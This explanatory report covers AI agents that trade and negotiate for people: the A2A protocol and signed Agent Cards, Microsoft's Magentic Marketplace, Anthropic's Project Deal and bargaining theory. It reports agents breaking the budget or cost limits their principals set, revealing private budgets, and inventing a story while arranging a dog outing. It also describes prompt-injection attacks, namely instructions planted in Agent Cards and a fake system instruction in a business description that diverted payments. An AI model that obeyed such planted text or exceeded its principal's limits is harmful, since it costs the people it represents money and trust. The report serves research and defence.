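Next, the carrier needs a code for the goods lift, and its agent changes the state to *auth required*. This change does not itself give the carrier permission to use the lift. Ghumare explains that the code should be sent through a separate channel, because any agent relaying the messages could read a code included in them. The carrier's agent also cannot assume that a code supplied for one request covers later requests in the same task.

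On Saturday morning the van breaks down, and the carrier's agent marks the task as *failed*. The client now knows that this task will not resume, and it can start a new one with another carrier. But the agents still have to settle where the cabinet is, who pays for the delay and whether the lift code still works, because the *failed* state does not cover these points. If the carrier's agent had crashed instead, it might never have reported the failure. Ghumare notes that the sample setup keeps tasks only in temporary memory, so the remote agent loses its record of them if it restarts.

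A second carrier delivers the cabinet. Its agent marks the new task as *completed* and attaches a delivery note as an artifact. A2A links the note to the task, but the remote agent alone decides whether the work is complete. The protocol has no step for the client to accept or dispute that decision. If the servers do not start, the client can open another task in the same context but cannot reopen the completed one.

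These agents share a *syntax* because each can recognise the parts of the other's messages. They share a *meaning* only if they agree on what would make a message true. A2A largely provides the syntax, but it defines meaning mainly for its own operations, such as what a client can do after a task has failed. Words such as "insured" or "delivered" get their meaning from the agents or from a contract.

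A language model can often interpret a description it has never seen before, so agents that use one need a shared vocabulary less than FIPA's agents did. But the model may misinterpret the description without anyone noticing. An older program would probably have rejected an unknown term, and a developer would then have seen the problem.

### What a signed card proves

The client uses the Agent Card to decide where to send its work, so a false card can direct that work to an attacker. Ghumare describes two attacks that the security company Palo Alto Networks identified. In one, the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address for messages. In the other, the attacker puts instructions in the card's descriptions or example requests, and the client's language model may follow those instructions when it reads the card.

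A digital signature lets a client detect changes to a card. The publisher first converts the card to a standard form, with a fixed order of fields and no unnecessary spaces, so that the same content always gives the same text. It then uses its secret private key to calculate a signature from this text and adds the signature to the card. The client repeats the conversion, leaving out the signature, and uses the publisher's matching public key to check the signature against the resulting text. If anyone has changed the address since the publisher signed the card, the check fails.

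A successful check proves that someone with the private key signed this exact card, but not who that person is. A fraudster could create a key pair, sign a card in a well-known carrier's name and include a link to the matching public key. The client therefore has to use a source it already trusts to confirm that the key belongs to the carrier. Ghumare writes that a signature protects the card's content, and that the client must separately decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key. This is more accurate than the description in Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), which promotes signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification".

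The client and the remote agent authenticate each other when they connect. The client checks the security certificate of the remote agent's website to confirm that it has reached the right domain. It then proves its own identity by a method listed on the card, such as a secret key or a sign-in token. This can prevent strangers from opening tasks in the company's name, but it does not show that either side's statements are true.

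A genuine carrier can sign a card that claims insurance it no longer has. The signature is still valid because nobody has altered the card, and it gives the company some evidence that the carrier made the claim, which may help enforce a penalty. To check whether the claim is true, the company needs evidence from someone else, such as a current certificate signed by the insurer. Wibowo and Polyzos treat vetting resources as a separate requirement for open systems, alongside protocols and discovery.

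### Formal properties of a task's life

Some failures result from the order of events rather than from a false statement. For example, agent A may delegate a task to agent B, which delegates it back to A, so neither ever finishes it. In *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025) propose a way to detect such problems. They model a host agent that divides a user's request into sub-tasks, and the lifecycle of each sub-task from creation to completion or failure. They define 16 properties for the host and 14 for the task lifecycle.

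The properties use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen over time. *Liveness* properties require something to happen eventually, while *safety* properties rule out unwanted events. One of the host's liveness properties can be written as:

AG(sub-task invoked → AF result returned)

AG means "at every point in every possible run", and AF means "eventually, whatever happens next". The formula therefore requires that whenever the host starts a sub-task, the sub-task eventually returns a result. One safety property prevents a sub-task from starting until the sub-tasks it depends on are complete. Another allows the host to use only agents that have passed validation.

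A2A alone does not guarantee the liveness property, because a task can remain in the *working* or *input required* state forever. Developers could add a time limit after which the host records a failure as the result. Even then, "eventually" sets no deadline in the formula, so a network that comes online a week late would satisfy it. The safety property about dependencies relies on accurate reports. If the installer's agent marks the cabling as complete when half the cables are missing, the desk tests can start without violating that property.

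Allegrini and colleagues based their models on the specifications and reference implementations of A2A and MCP. They list the models and properties as their contributions, but do not list a check of any deployed system. Developers can test for these properties, but defining them is not evidence that existing A2A systems satisfy them.

### Adoption by late 2026

Google announced A2A in April 2025 and in June gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. IBM had released a similar standard, the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), in March. According to Zuplo's *MCP, A2A, and Where ACP Went* (2026), the ACP team ended active development in August 2025 and began contributing its technology to A2A. A year later, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), A2A moved to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, which also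 hosts MCP. Rijo reports that by November 2026 the stable version of A2A was 1.0.1 and version 1.1 was a release candidate.

Payments between agents use separate standards, such as the Agent Payments Protocol. By April 2026, more than 60 payment and financial organisations supported it, according to the Linux Foundation.

A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back A2A and that companies use it in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built support for it into their cloud services. These claims come from the project itself, and an organisation can back a standard without using it much. The consultancy Emerton Data, for example, whose clients mostly automated one process at a time, told TechTarget that it used MCP heavily but had made little use of A2A so far.

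Published Agent Cards provide a more direct measure, though an imperfect one. In September 2026, *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, from the directory APIs.io, listed 421 providers with a card. Of these, 258 passed all the structural checks, 124 failed a major check and 36 were still at an outdated location. The directory described the checks as tests against version 1.0, but counted the field *supportedInterfaces*, which that version introduced, as an error, so some of the cards that failed may be correct.

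Many of the cards that passed declared version 0.3, which has a different format from version 1.0. Under the current rules, a remote agent must assume that a request without a version number uses 0.3, and it returns an error if it does not support that version. Ghumare recommends that developers list an address for each version on the same card so that older clients can still connect.

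## Matching customers to suppliers in Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace

An Agent Card describes one supplier, but a customer's agent usually has to choose between several. Microsoft researchers built a simulated market to study how language-model agents make that choice (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025, *Magentic Marketplace*). The best agents chose well from a short list of good candidates, but every model the researchers could test had a strong tendency to accept the first proposal it received.

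### How the market works

Each customer and each business in the simulation has an agent. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the smaller has 33 and 99. The businesses, all invented, were Mexican restaurants in some runs and building contractors in others.

A customer's agent starts with a request, such as one for crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. It searches the market's catalogue, which returns the names and short descriptions of businesses. It has to message the businesses' agents to find out about prices and amenities, and they answer from their own records. A business's agent can then send an order proposal with the items, quantities and prices. Unlike A2A, the market has a separate message type for these offers. The customer's agent accepts by sending a payment that identifies the proposal.

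The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, and Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 from Anthropic. They also tested three smaller models that anyone can download: GPT-OSS-20b, Qwen3-4b and Qwen3-14b.

They measured each purchase by the customer's *utility*:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order includes every item and amenity the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items. If a customer wants outdoor seating and two dishes that together cost $15 on average, the value is $30. A restaurant that meets every requirement and charges $14 gives a utility of 16. One that charges $11 but has no outdoor seating gives −11, because the fit is 0 and the customer still pays. *Consumer welfare* is the sum of these utilities over all completed purchases. If one customer makes the first purchase and another makes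 the second, consumer welfare is 5.

### Better search helps, but longer lists do not

The researchers compared two kinds of search. In the realistic version, the agent wrote its own query and received pages of ten businesses, selected by their menus. In the ideal version, it received the three businesses that best matched the request and only had to question them and choose.

With realistic search, the larger commercial models produced more welfare than either a random choice among restaurants with the right dishes or a rule that chose the cheapest of these restaurants without checking amenities. With ideal search, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Welfare generally fell more for the smaller models when they had to search for themselves. Qwen3-14b did badly with both kinds of search, sometimes stopping before paying and sometimes buying from several businesses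 for no clear reason.

Welfare fell when the researchers raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, even though an agent can read a hundred descriptions far faster than a person can. The drop was 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate what it can do.

Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they had found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more than a hundred, but its welfare still fell from about 1,700 to 1,350, according to Microsoft's web article *Magentic Marketplace*. Bansal and colleagues suggest that conversations with unsuitable businesses fill the agent's context and make it more likely that a poor proposal arrives early. This is most harmful if the agent accepts early proposals.

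### Why the fastest supplier wins

The agents did accept early proposals. Microsoft gives these shares for the first, second and third proposals that an agent received:

| Model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4b | 100% | 0% | 0% |

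Every figure is a multiple of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each model made only about 15 choices. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the pattern is the same for every model in the table. GPT-4.1 had the most balanced result, in the contractor market, where it accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

Accepting the first satisfactory offer may be the best choice when a task quickly loses value, and Smith's Contract Net allowed it. In Magentic Marketplace, however, the utility formula did not include time, so an agent lost no utility by waiting for other proposals.

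In the office move, suppose two carriers quote for moving the server cabinet. One replies within a second and asks £600, while the other takes a minute to check its van and insurance, then asks £500. If the company's agent has already paid the first carrier, an even lower quote from the second would not have helped. It could have won only by replying sooner, perhaps by skipping the checks. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. If real agents behaved the same way, businesses would gain more from faster replies than from lower prices or better service.

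### False claims and planted instructions

The researchers also tested whether a business could win customers by adding misleading text to its description. One version claimed false credentials, such as a Michelin Guide listing. Another used invented reviews and a claim of 50,000 satisfied customers as *social proof*, meaning evidence that other people approve. A third warned of food poisoning at competing restaurants.

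Two other versions used *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a language model will read, such as a web page, an email, an Agent Card or a message from another agent. The attack is possible because the model receives its principal's instructions and text from strangers in the same context, and does not reliably distinguish between them. Unlike a false credential, which gives the agent bad information for its decision, a planted instruction is meant to replace the agent's task. The possible damage depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can make payments may pay the attacker, and one that can read private files may leak them.

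The basic injection contained a fake end to the restaurant's description, followed by a fake system instruction for agents to always choose this restaurant. The stronger one contained an emergency announcement and claims that competitors were closed or under criminal investigation.

| Model | False credentials and social proof | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
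| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | The stronger version diverted some payments |
| GPT-4o | Some increase in payments to the manipulator | All payments went to the manipulator |
| GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b | Clear increase in payments to the manipulator | All payments went to the manipulator |

The paper describes GPT-4.1 as resistant to manipulation, but a caption in Microsoft's article says it is significantly more vulnerable than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Qwen3-14b completed too few payments to show whether manipulation affected it.

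The false claims in these tests were also easy to recognise as advertising, since many were in capital letters. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) suggests that calmer claims can work better. In its experiment, three models chose between a well-known brand and an invented one with identical specifications. Claims of authority or social proof overcame the known brand's advantage in 50–73% of cases, while sales pressure, such as warnings of scarcity, did so in only 10–13%. In one model, authority claims succeeded 55% of the time when worded moderately but only 8.8% when worded aggressively. A model that ignored the aggressive claims in Magentic Marketplace might therefore still believe more moderate ones.

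### Newer models still favour what comes first

Experiments in 2026 found related biases in newer models. They mostly varied the order of a list, whereas Bansal and colleagues also recorded the order in which proposals arrived, so the later experiments do not exactly replicate theirs.

In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and nano, chose between pairs of software tools. When the two descriptions were identical, the models chose the tool listed first about 72 percentage points more often than the one listed second. Unverifiable praise, such as "world-class", raised a tool's share of choices by about 43 points. In an exploratory test, Claude preferred the tool listed second. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) had already found that position effects differ between models, and that updating a model can shift sales from one seller to another even if no product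 has changed.

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of recent models, and two of its researchers had also worked on Magentic Marketplace. Its agents shopped on nine simulated websites, where exactly one product best met each request. They bought that product 78.6% of the time on a neutral version of the sites. On a version that contained no false facts but used common sales methods, such as sponsored listings and fees that appear late in the purchase, they bought it only 17.3% of the time.

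In one test, Li and colleagues moved an inferior product into a sponsored position near the top of the results. Before the move, agents looked at the product in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. Afterwards, they looked at it in all 60 and bought it in 48. Most of the extra sales therefore came from agents treating the product differently, rather than from more agents seeing it.

More reasoning helped when there were few products. On a site with about 70 products per task, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best one 51.7% of the time with low reasoning effort and 90% with high effort, despite the sales methods. On a site with 2,112 products, the same model with high effort succeeded in 90% of neutral runs but in none of the 50 runs with sales methods. The newer model was much better at comparing a small set of products, but in all of those 50 runs it still stopped on the first of 88 pages and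 bought an acceptable but inferior product.

### Stable matching and the preferences it requires

In Magentic Marketplace, the best possible result gives each customer the cheapest suitable business, even if several customers choose the same one. Choosing becomes more complicated when suppliers have limited capacity. A carrier with one van free on Saturday can accept only one of the customers who want it, and it may prefer some customers to others.

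Gale and Shapley's *deferred acceptance* algorithm matches customers to suppliers without using prices. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) describes its steps. Each customer applies to its favourite supplier. Each supplier provisionally keeps its best application and rejects the others. Rejected customers apply to their next choice, and a supplier replaces the customer it has kept if a better one applies. The process ends when no rejected customer has an acceptable supplier left to try.

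The result is *stable*, meaning that everyone prefers their partner to having none, and no customer and supplier would both prefer each other to the partners they got. Applying early gives a customer no advantage, because suppliers commit only at the end.

Suppose two customers, Ann and Bob, each need a carrier, and the carriers North and South can each serve one of them. Their preferences are:

| Participant | First choice | Second choice |
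|---|---|---|
| Ann | North | South |
| Bob | South | North |
| North | Bob | Ann |
| South | Ann | Bob |

Ann applies to North and Bob applies to South. Each carrier keeps the only application it receives, so both customers get their first choice and both carriers get their second choice.

North can do better by falsely claiming that Ann is unacceptable and rejecting her. She then applies to South, which prefers her to Bob and drops him. Bob then applies to North, and both carriers have their first choice. The lie is risky because if South preferred Bob, it would reject Ann, and North would have no customer.

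Customers cannot gain by lying when they are the ones who apply. If the carriers applied instead, they would have no reason to lie, but the customers might. Roth proved that no procedure can always produce a stable match and make honesty the best strategy for everyone.

Hoshino and colleagues tested several matching procedures with agents based on language models. The procedures generally produced more stable and efficient matches than free negotiation between the agents. The agents also reported their preferences honestly much more often than people had in comparable experiments. In a review of human studies of deferred acceptance, only 30–70% of participants had told the truth. But the agents' honesty did not always match their incentives, as they were sometimes more honest under a procedure where lying can help than under one where it never does. It is therefore unclear how they would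 behave if their principals told them to look for advantageous lies.

Deferred acceptance also requires each participant to rank the partners it would accept, with no ties. A customer in Magentic Marketplace cannot rank businesses from their descriptions, because a phrase like "A lively, welcoming space" does not show whether a restaurant has parking or what it charges for flautas. The customer's agent would have to question up to 300 businesses before it could rank them all, and the ranking could change if a business lowered its price during bargaining.

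Suppliers also have a reason to write descriptions that win customers, even if those descriptions are less informative. *Toolflation* (2026) studied markets in which software agents sold tools and could change the descriptions that buyers saw. Agents running on five recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote their descriptions in 77–100% of their turns. The experiment gave the agents a tool for rewriting descriptions and switched off their other built-in tools, so sellers would probably do this less often elsewhere. Even so, suppliers may change a free-text profile as often as they are able to.

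### Remedies and their weaknesses

The simplest remedy for first-proposal bias would be for the market's software to hold all proposals until a deadline and then release them together, so that replying quickly would bring no benefit. However, the delay may be a problem for urgent tasks. The agent also still has to read the proposals in some order, so it may choose the first one in the list.

Putting the proposals in random order treats suppliers more fairly but does not help the customer. If an agent always chooses the first of two proposals, each supplier wins half the time, and the customer gets the better offer only half the time. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) warns that averaging results across both orders can make a biased model look neutral. Showing the agent the same pair in both orders is safer. If its choice changes, the order determined the result, and the agent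 should compare the offers again or ask its principal.

Instructions alone do not seem to be enough. In *Advertising to Agents*, a warning about sales language changed the behaviour of only one model out of five. Li and colleagues had more success with changes to the harness. Their harness made the agent write down the customer's requirements before it began shopping, and these then stayed fixed. It also gave the agent a tool to check, before buying, whether it had searched enough and whether any missing fact could change its choice. On the site with 2,112 products, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 0% to 80% with this harness, but only to 13.3% when the researchers just put similar advice in its instructions. In tests on the smaller site, the new harness took 2.6 times as long as the ordinary one, and it helped a weaker model much less.

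Training may also reduce the bias. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) compares two transcripts of an agent that sells to three buyers. Before training, the agent dealt only with the buyer who made the highest opening offer and sold for $19, which was 25 cents above cost. After training, it approached all three and sold for $32.50. Two transcripts are too few to show how often training would produce this change.

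None of these methods helps if the agent compares false information. The market could give the agent only verified facts in fixed fields, such as insurance confirmed by a signed certificate. Ordinary software could then remove unsuitable offers and sort the rest by price. The agent would never read descriptions, so instructions planted in them would have no effect. But verification costs money and certificates can become outdated. Fixed fields also leave out unusual requirements, which are the main reason to let agents ask questions in ordinary language.

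Reputation scores can cover qualities that no certificate does, such as whether a carrier usually arrives on time. The market has to calculate them from its own records, because a score in a supplier's own description is just another form of social proof. If only completed purchases count, first-proposal bias also affects the scores, because a supplier that replies slowly makes few sales and receives few ratings. In the theoretical model of *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026), the market also learns from customers who inspect a product and decide that it does not suit them. This feedback would give slower suppliers a record too, but a competitor could damage that record by sending many false enquiries. A supplier with a bad score can register under a new name. The market can discourage this by giving newcomers low scores, but honest newcomers would then find it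 harder to win their first customers.

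## Negotiating for people in Anthropic's Project Deal

The customers in Magentic Marketplace were simulated, so nobody lost money on a bad purchase. In December 2025, Anthropic set up a market in which language-model agents traded real belongings for 69 of its employees. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), published in April, reports that the agents completed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. People represented by a stronger model got better prices, but those with a weaker one did not seem to notice their disadvantage.

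### How the agents traded

Claude first interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes. It asked what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agent should negotiate. The answers went into the system prompt of that person's agent. Each volunteer had a budget of $100, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold.

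The agents traded on Slack, where software chose agents at random and each chosen agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They bargained in ordinary language without a set protocol, and they could not consult the people they represented. The volunteers later met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. Anthropic says it would not recommend giving agents this much independence outside an experiment.

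Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time, with the same people. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each volunteer had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. Only one market, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges, and the volunteers did not learn which one until they had completed a survey. Opus might sell an item in one market and Haiku might sell the same item in another, so Anthropic could compare the prices they got.

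The interviews were short, so the agents had to guess many details. One bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Another, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, invented a story about moving into a new home. That story was harmless, but an invented detail about an item for sale could mislead a buyer.

### What a stronger model was worth

Volunteers completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. In the two mixed markets, 44 items sold once through each model, and Opus got an average of $3.64 more per item. For example, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers competed for it. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35.

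A wider comparison covered all four markets and accounted for the models on both sides. For the same item, a seller with Opus received $2.68 more than one with Haiku, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12, so these differences were large for a typical purchase. They may partly reflect better choices of trading partner rather than better bargaining, because the comparison includes only completed deals.

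The volunteers rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Some deals could still have been unfair, because those that favoured the seller would cancel out those that favoured the buyer in the average. The volunteers also ranked their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. A difference this small could easily be due to chance, although a larger survey might have found a real preference.

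These volunteers could at least compare four sets of results. In an ordinary market, people would see only one, so they would find it even harder to tell that their agent had done badly.

The price gap may be a different size elsewhere. The volunteers all worked for Anthropic, which made the models, and they were trading cheap items with colleagues. One told his agent that he wanted people to think of him as nice and not as a haggler. All the agents used models from one family. Anthropic also did little to make the market competitive, whereas a company's sales agent might try much harder to exploit a weak buyer.

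### Dividing the gain from a sale

How well an agent bargained depends on both the sale price and the reservation prices. Suppose a seller's reservation price for a bicycle is $40, the least they would accept, and a buyer's is $70, the most they would pay. At any price in between, their gains add up to $30. At $55, each gains $15. At $65, the seller gains $25 and the buyer gains $5. If they fail to agree, they miss out on the $30.

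The mathematician John Nash gave a general argument for the equal split. Under certain assumptions about rationality and symmetry, the parties should choose the deal with the highest product of their gains. For a price *p*, the product here is (*p* − 40)(70 − *p*), which is highest at $55.

A modest difference in price can make a large difference to how much someone gains. If the ruby's owner would have accepted $30, they gained $5 when Haiku sold it and $35 when Opus did. Opus's price was less than twice Haiku's, but the gain was seven times as large.

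### Deciding who concedes next

Project Deal's agents could bargain however they liked, but earlier researchers tried to fix the steps in advance. *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) describes the *monotonic concession protocol*, in which both agents make an offer at the same time in each round. After the first round, an agent can only repeat its last offer or concede. The agents have a deal when one offers at least as much as the other is asking for. If both do so in the same round, a coin toss decides which offer they use. If neither concedes in a round, the negotiation ends without a deal.

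An agent that concedes too readily gets a poor price, and one that never concedes may lose the deal. The economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed that the agent less willing to risk a breakdown should concede next. If an agent gains nothing when the talks fail, its willingness to take that risk is:

risk = (gain from own offer − gain from the other's offer) / gain from own offer

The top of the fraction is what the agent gives up by accepting the other's offer, and the bottom is what it loses if the talks fail. An agent with a high result therefore has relatively little to lose from a breakdown.

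In the bicycle example, suppose the seller opens at $68 and the buyer at $46. Each agent then concedes the smallest whole-dollar amount that makes the other agent the next to concede.

| Seller asks | Buyer offers | Seller's risk | Buyer's risk | Who concedes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $68 | $46 | 22/28 = 0.79 | 22/24 = 0.92 | Seller |
| $63 | $46 | 17/23 = 0.74 | 17/24 = 0.71 | Buyer |
| $63 | $48 | 15/23 = 0.65 | 15/22 = 0.68 | Seller |
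| $61 | $48 | 13/21 = 0.62 | 13/22 = 0.59 | Buyer |

The offers continue to converge until both are $55, which is Nash's solution. The economist John Harsanyi showed that two agents using Zeuthen's rule will reach this solution.

The seller can calculate the buyer's risk only if it knows that the buyer would pay up to $70. When a deal involves more than a price, an agent may not know what would count as a concession. For example, an earlier delivery date could help one buyer and inconvenience another. Endriss (2006) notes in *Bilateral Negotiation* that the protocol requires each agent to know the other's preferences, which is not always realistic.

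The agents could tell each other their reservation prices, but each would have a reason to lie. If the seller claimed a minimum of $60, the equal split would move to $65 and the seller would gain $25 instead of $15. If the buyer also lied and claimed a maximum of $50, no deal would seem possible, and they would miss the $30 gain between them.

### Why some worthwhile deals fail

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining procedure can completely solve this problem. Their theorem covers one seller and one buyer of a single item that they cannot divide. Each knows only its own reservation price and cares only about its average profit. The two reservation prices are independent, and each could be anywhere within a known range. The ranges overlap, so a worthwhile deal is possible but not certain. Under these conditions, no procedure can meet all four of these requirements:

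- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.
- Honesty is each party's best strategy if the other is honest.
- Neither party expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside the deal has to add money.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which makes honest bids worthwhile in auctions for tasks, meets the first three. For the bicycle, it would charge the buyer the seller's $40 and pay the seller the buyer's $70, so someone else would have to provide the $30 difference.

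Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed a simple auction that shows how large the loss can be when nobody adds money. The seller and buyer each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between the two. Suppose the seller's reservation price *s* and the buyer's reservation price *b* are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. In the *linear equilibrium*, each party's sealed price is a straight-line function of its reservation price, and neither can do better by changing its strategy alone:

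seller's price = (2/3)*s* + 1/4

buyer's price = (2/3)*b* + 1/12

The buyer's price reaches the seller's only if *b* − *s* is at least 1/4. The average gain is the integral of *g*(1 − *g*), where *g* is the gap between the reservation prices. This comes to 1/6 over all gaps from 0 to 1, and 9/64 over the gaps from 1/4 to 1, when trade occurs. The auction achieves 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84%.

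If the scale runs from $0 to $100 instead, the bicycle seller asks $51.67 and the buyer bids $55, so they trade at $53.33. A buyer willing to pay only $60 would bid $48.33 and miss a deal with a total gain of $20. In this model, 7 out of 16 worthwhile deals fail, but they are the ones with the smallest gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure produces a larger average gain in this case while meeting the other three requirements.

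Faster or cleverer agents cannot remove this loss, because it results from private information rather than poor bargaining. Agents that stayed honest even when lying would help them could reduce it, and Hoshino and colleagues found some such honesty in their matching experiments. However, a person with an honest agent would do badly whenever the other agent lied. Project Deal does not show how large the loss was. Most of its more than 500 listed items went unsold, but nobody knows how many had a buyer willing to pay the seller's minimum.

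### Agents that break their own limits

Bargaining theory assumes that an agent will refuse a deal that is worse than no deal. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with nine models, which bargained over real products, from electronics to houses, in simulated sales. The buyers' budgets ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's cost. Each agent had instructions to reject any deal outside its limit, but every model sometimes broke them. The table gives the rates for six of the nine.

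| Model | Went over budget as buyer | Sold below cost as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |

Buyers' agents went over budget only when the budget was below the retail price, so this error would mainly affect people with little money to spare. Some agents with large budgets revealed the budget when the seller asked, despite instructions to keep it private unless necessary, and then paid more than the retail price. Other agents kept asking for a discount after the seller had named its lowest price, until the talks reached the 30-round limit.

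A person can prevent overspending without a better model by using ordinary software that refuses any payment above the budget, whatever the agent has agreed to. A seller can block sales below cost in the same way. But these limits don't prevent a bad deal within them, such as paying $69 for the bicycle.

Zhu and colleagues also found that the side with the weaker agent got a worse price. Compared with deals that had DeepSeek-R1 on both sides, buyers with weaker models paid 1–2% more, and sellers with weaker models received 7–14% less. These averages come from only 39 negotiations, and expensive houses have a large effect on them. The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's in this experiment, whereas in Project Deal the two mattered about equally.

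### Checking offers before delivery

Software can also check the negotiation itself. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, propose a format for offers and acceptances sent over A2A, which has no standard one. Each offer includes its turn number, the deadline and the proposed division. An acceptance must identify the offer it accepts.

A program between the agents checks every message before delivery. It confirms, for example, that the turn numbers are in order, that nobody has changed the deadline and that the agents have not allocated more than 100% of anything. If a message breaks one of these rules, the program returns it to the sender with an error, and the A2A task changes to the *input required* state. If an agent makes an offer that is worse for itself than its previous one, the program delivers it with a warning, because the agent may be confused. An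 ordinary concession also triggers this warning, so the warning alone cannot identify a mistake.

The researchers tested this on a bargaining problem whose solution is easy to miss. Two agents divided 100 units each of goods A and B. The first agent valued A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the second valued them the other way round. If each agent takes all of the good it prefers, the total value is 400. If they split both goods equally, it is 300, or 75% of the best result. Two small models from Meta each negotiated 30 times under three conditions. Both agents in a negotiation used the same model.

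| Model | Condition | Reached agreement | Average share of best total | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format with checks | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
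| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format with checks | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

The averages in the table cover only negotiations that ended in agreement. Albayaydh and Zhao read the three apparent failures of Llama 3.1 in free conversation and found that two were agreements their software had missed. Its true success rate was therefore about 97%, so the fixed format had less room to improve it than the table suggests.

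The checks made results more consistent but barely changed the averages. An equal split of both goods passes every check because the rules cover only the form of an offer, not whether the agents looked for a better one. The checks also cannot detect misleading language in a correctly formatted message.

In a second test, three agents that valued an item at 40, 65 and 90 bid for it under the second-price rule. With both models, the agent with the highest value won in all 30 auctions. That agent always bid exactly 90 with Llama 4 Scout, but with Llama 3.1 it did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. An incentive-compatible procedure therefore does not guarantee that a model will bid honestly. These bidding errors did no harm because the next-highest value was only 65, but against a closer rival the agent could have missed a profitable purchase or overpaid.

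In a third test, three agents had to agree on how to share five tasks, and they succeeded in only one of 24 attempts. The researchers think the required message format and the six-round limit may have made the test too hard for a small model. They did not test a strong model against a weak one, so it is unclear whether checks would narrow the gap found in Project Deal.

### Whether agents make bargaining cheap and fair

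Project Deal supports the idea that agents can let people bargain with little effort. After a short interview with each volunteer, the agents found trading partners, exchanged offers and closed deals without taking any more of the volunteers' time. In the survey, 46% of respondents said they would pay for such a service. Agents could make it worthwhile to sell items that few people would spend an hour haggling over, such as the ping-pong balls, which an agent offered to buy for $3. Trading still involves other work, such as inspecting goods and dealing with people who do not deliver. Project Deal probably required little of this work because the buyers and sellers were colleagues.

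Agents may also reduce the advantage of people who like to haggle. Some volunteers told their agents to bargain aggressively, but this had no statistically significant effect on how often their items sold or how much they paid as buyers. Aggressive sellers did receive about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for this, the difference fell to about $1 and was no longer significant. People who undervalue their belongings may therefore still get lower prices through an agent. Anthropic acknowledges that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) reached a somewhat different conclusion, finding that people's demographics and the way they instruct their agents do affect the results.

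The advantage that good hagglers have may instead go to whoever has the better model. Zhu and colleagues warn that consumers using small models on their own devices could face large merchants with much more capable ones. If consumers don't notice the disadvantage, they have no reason to change agents. An independent tester could reveal the disadvantage by having agents bargain over items with known reservation prices and publishing each model's share of the gain.

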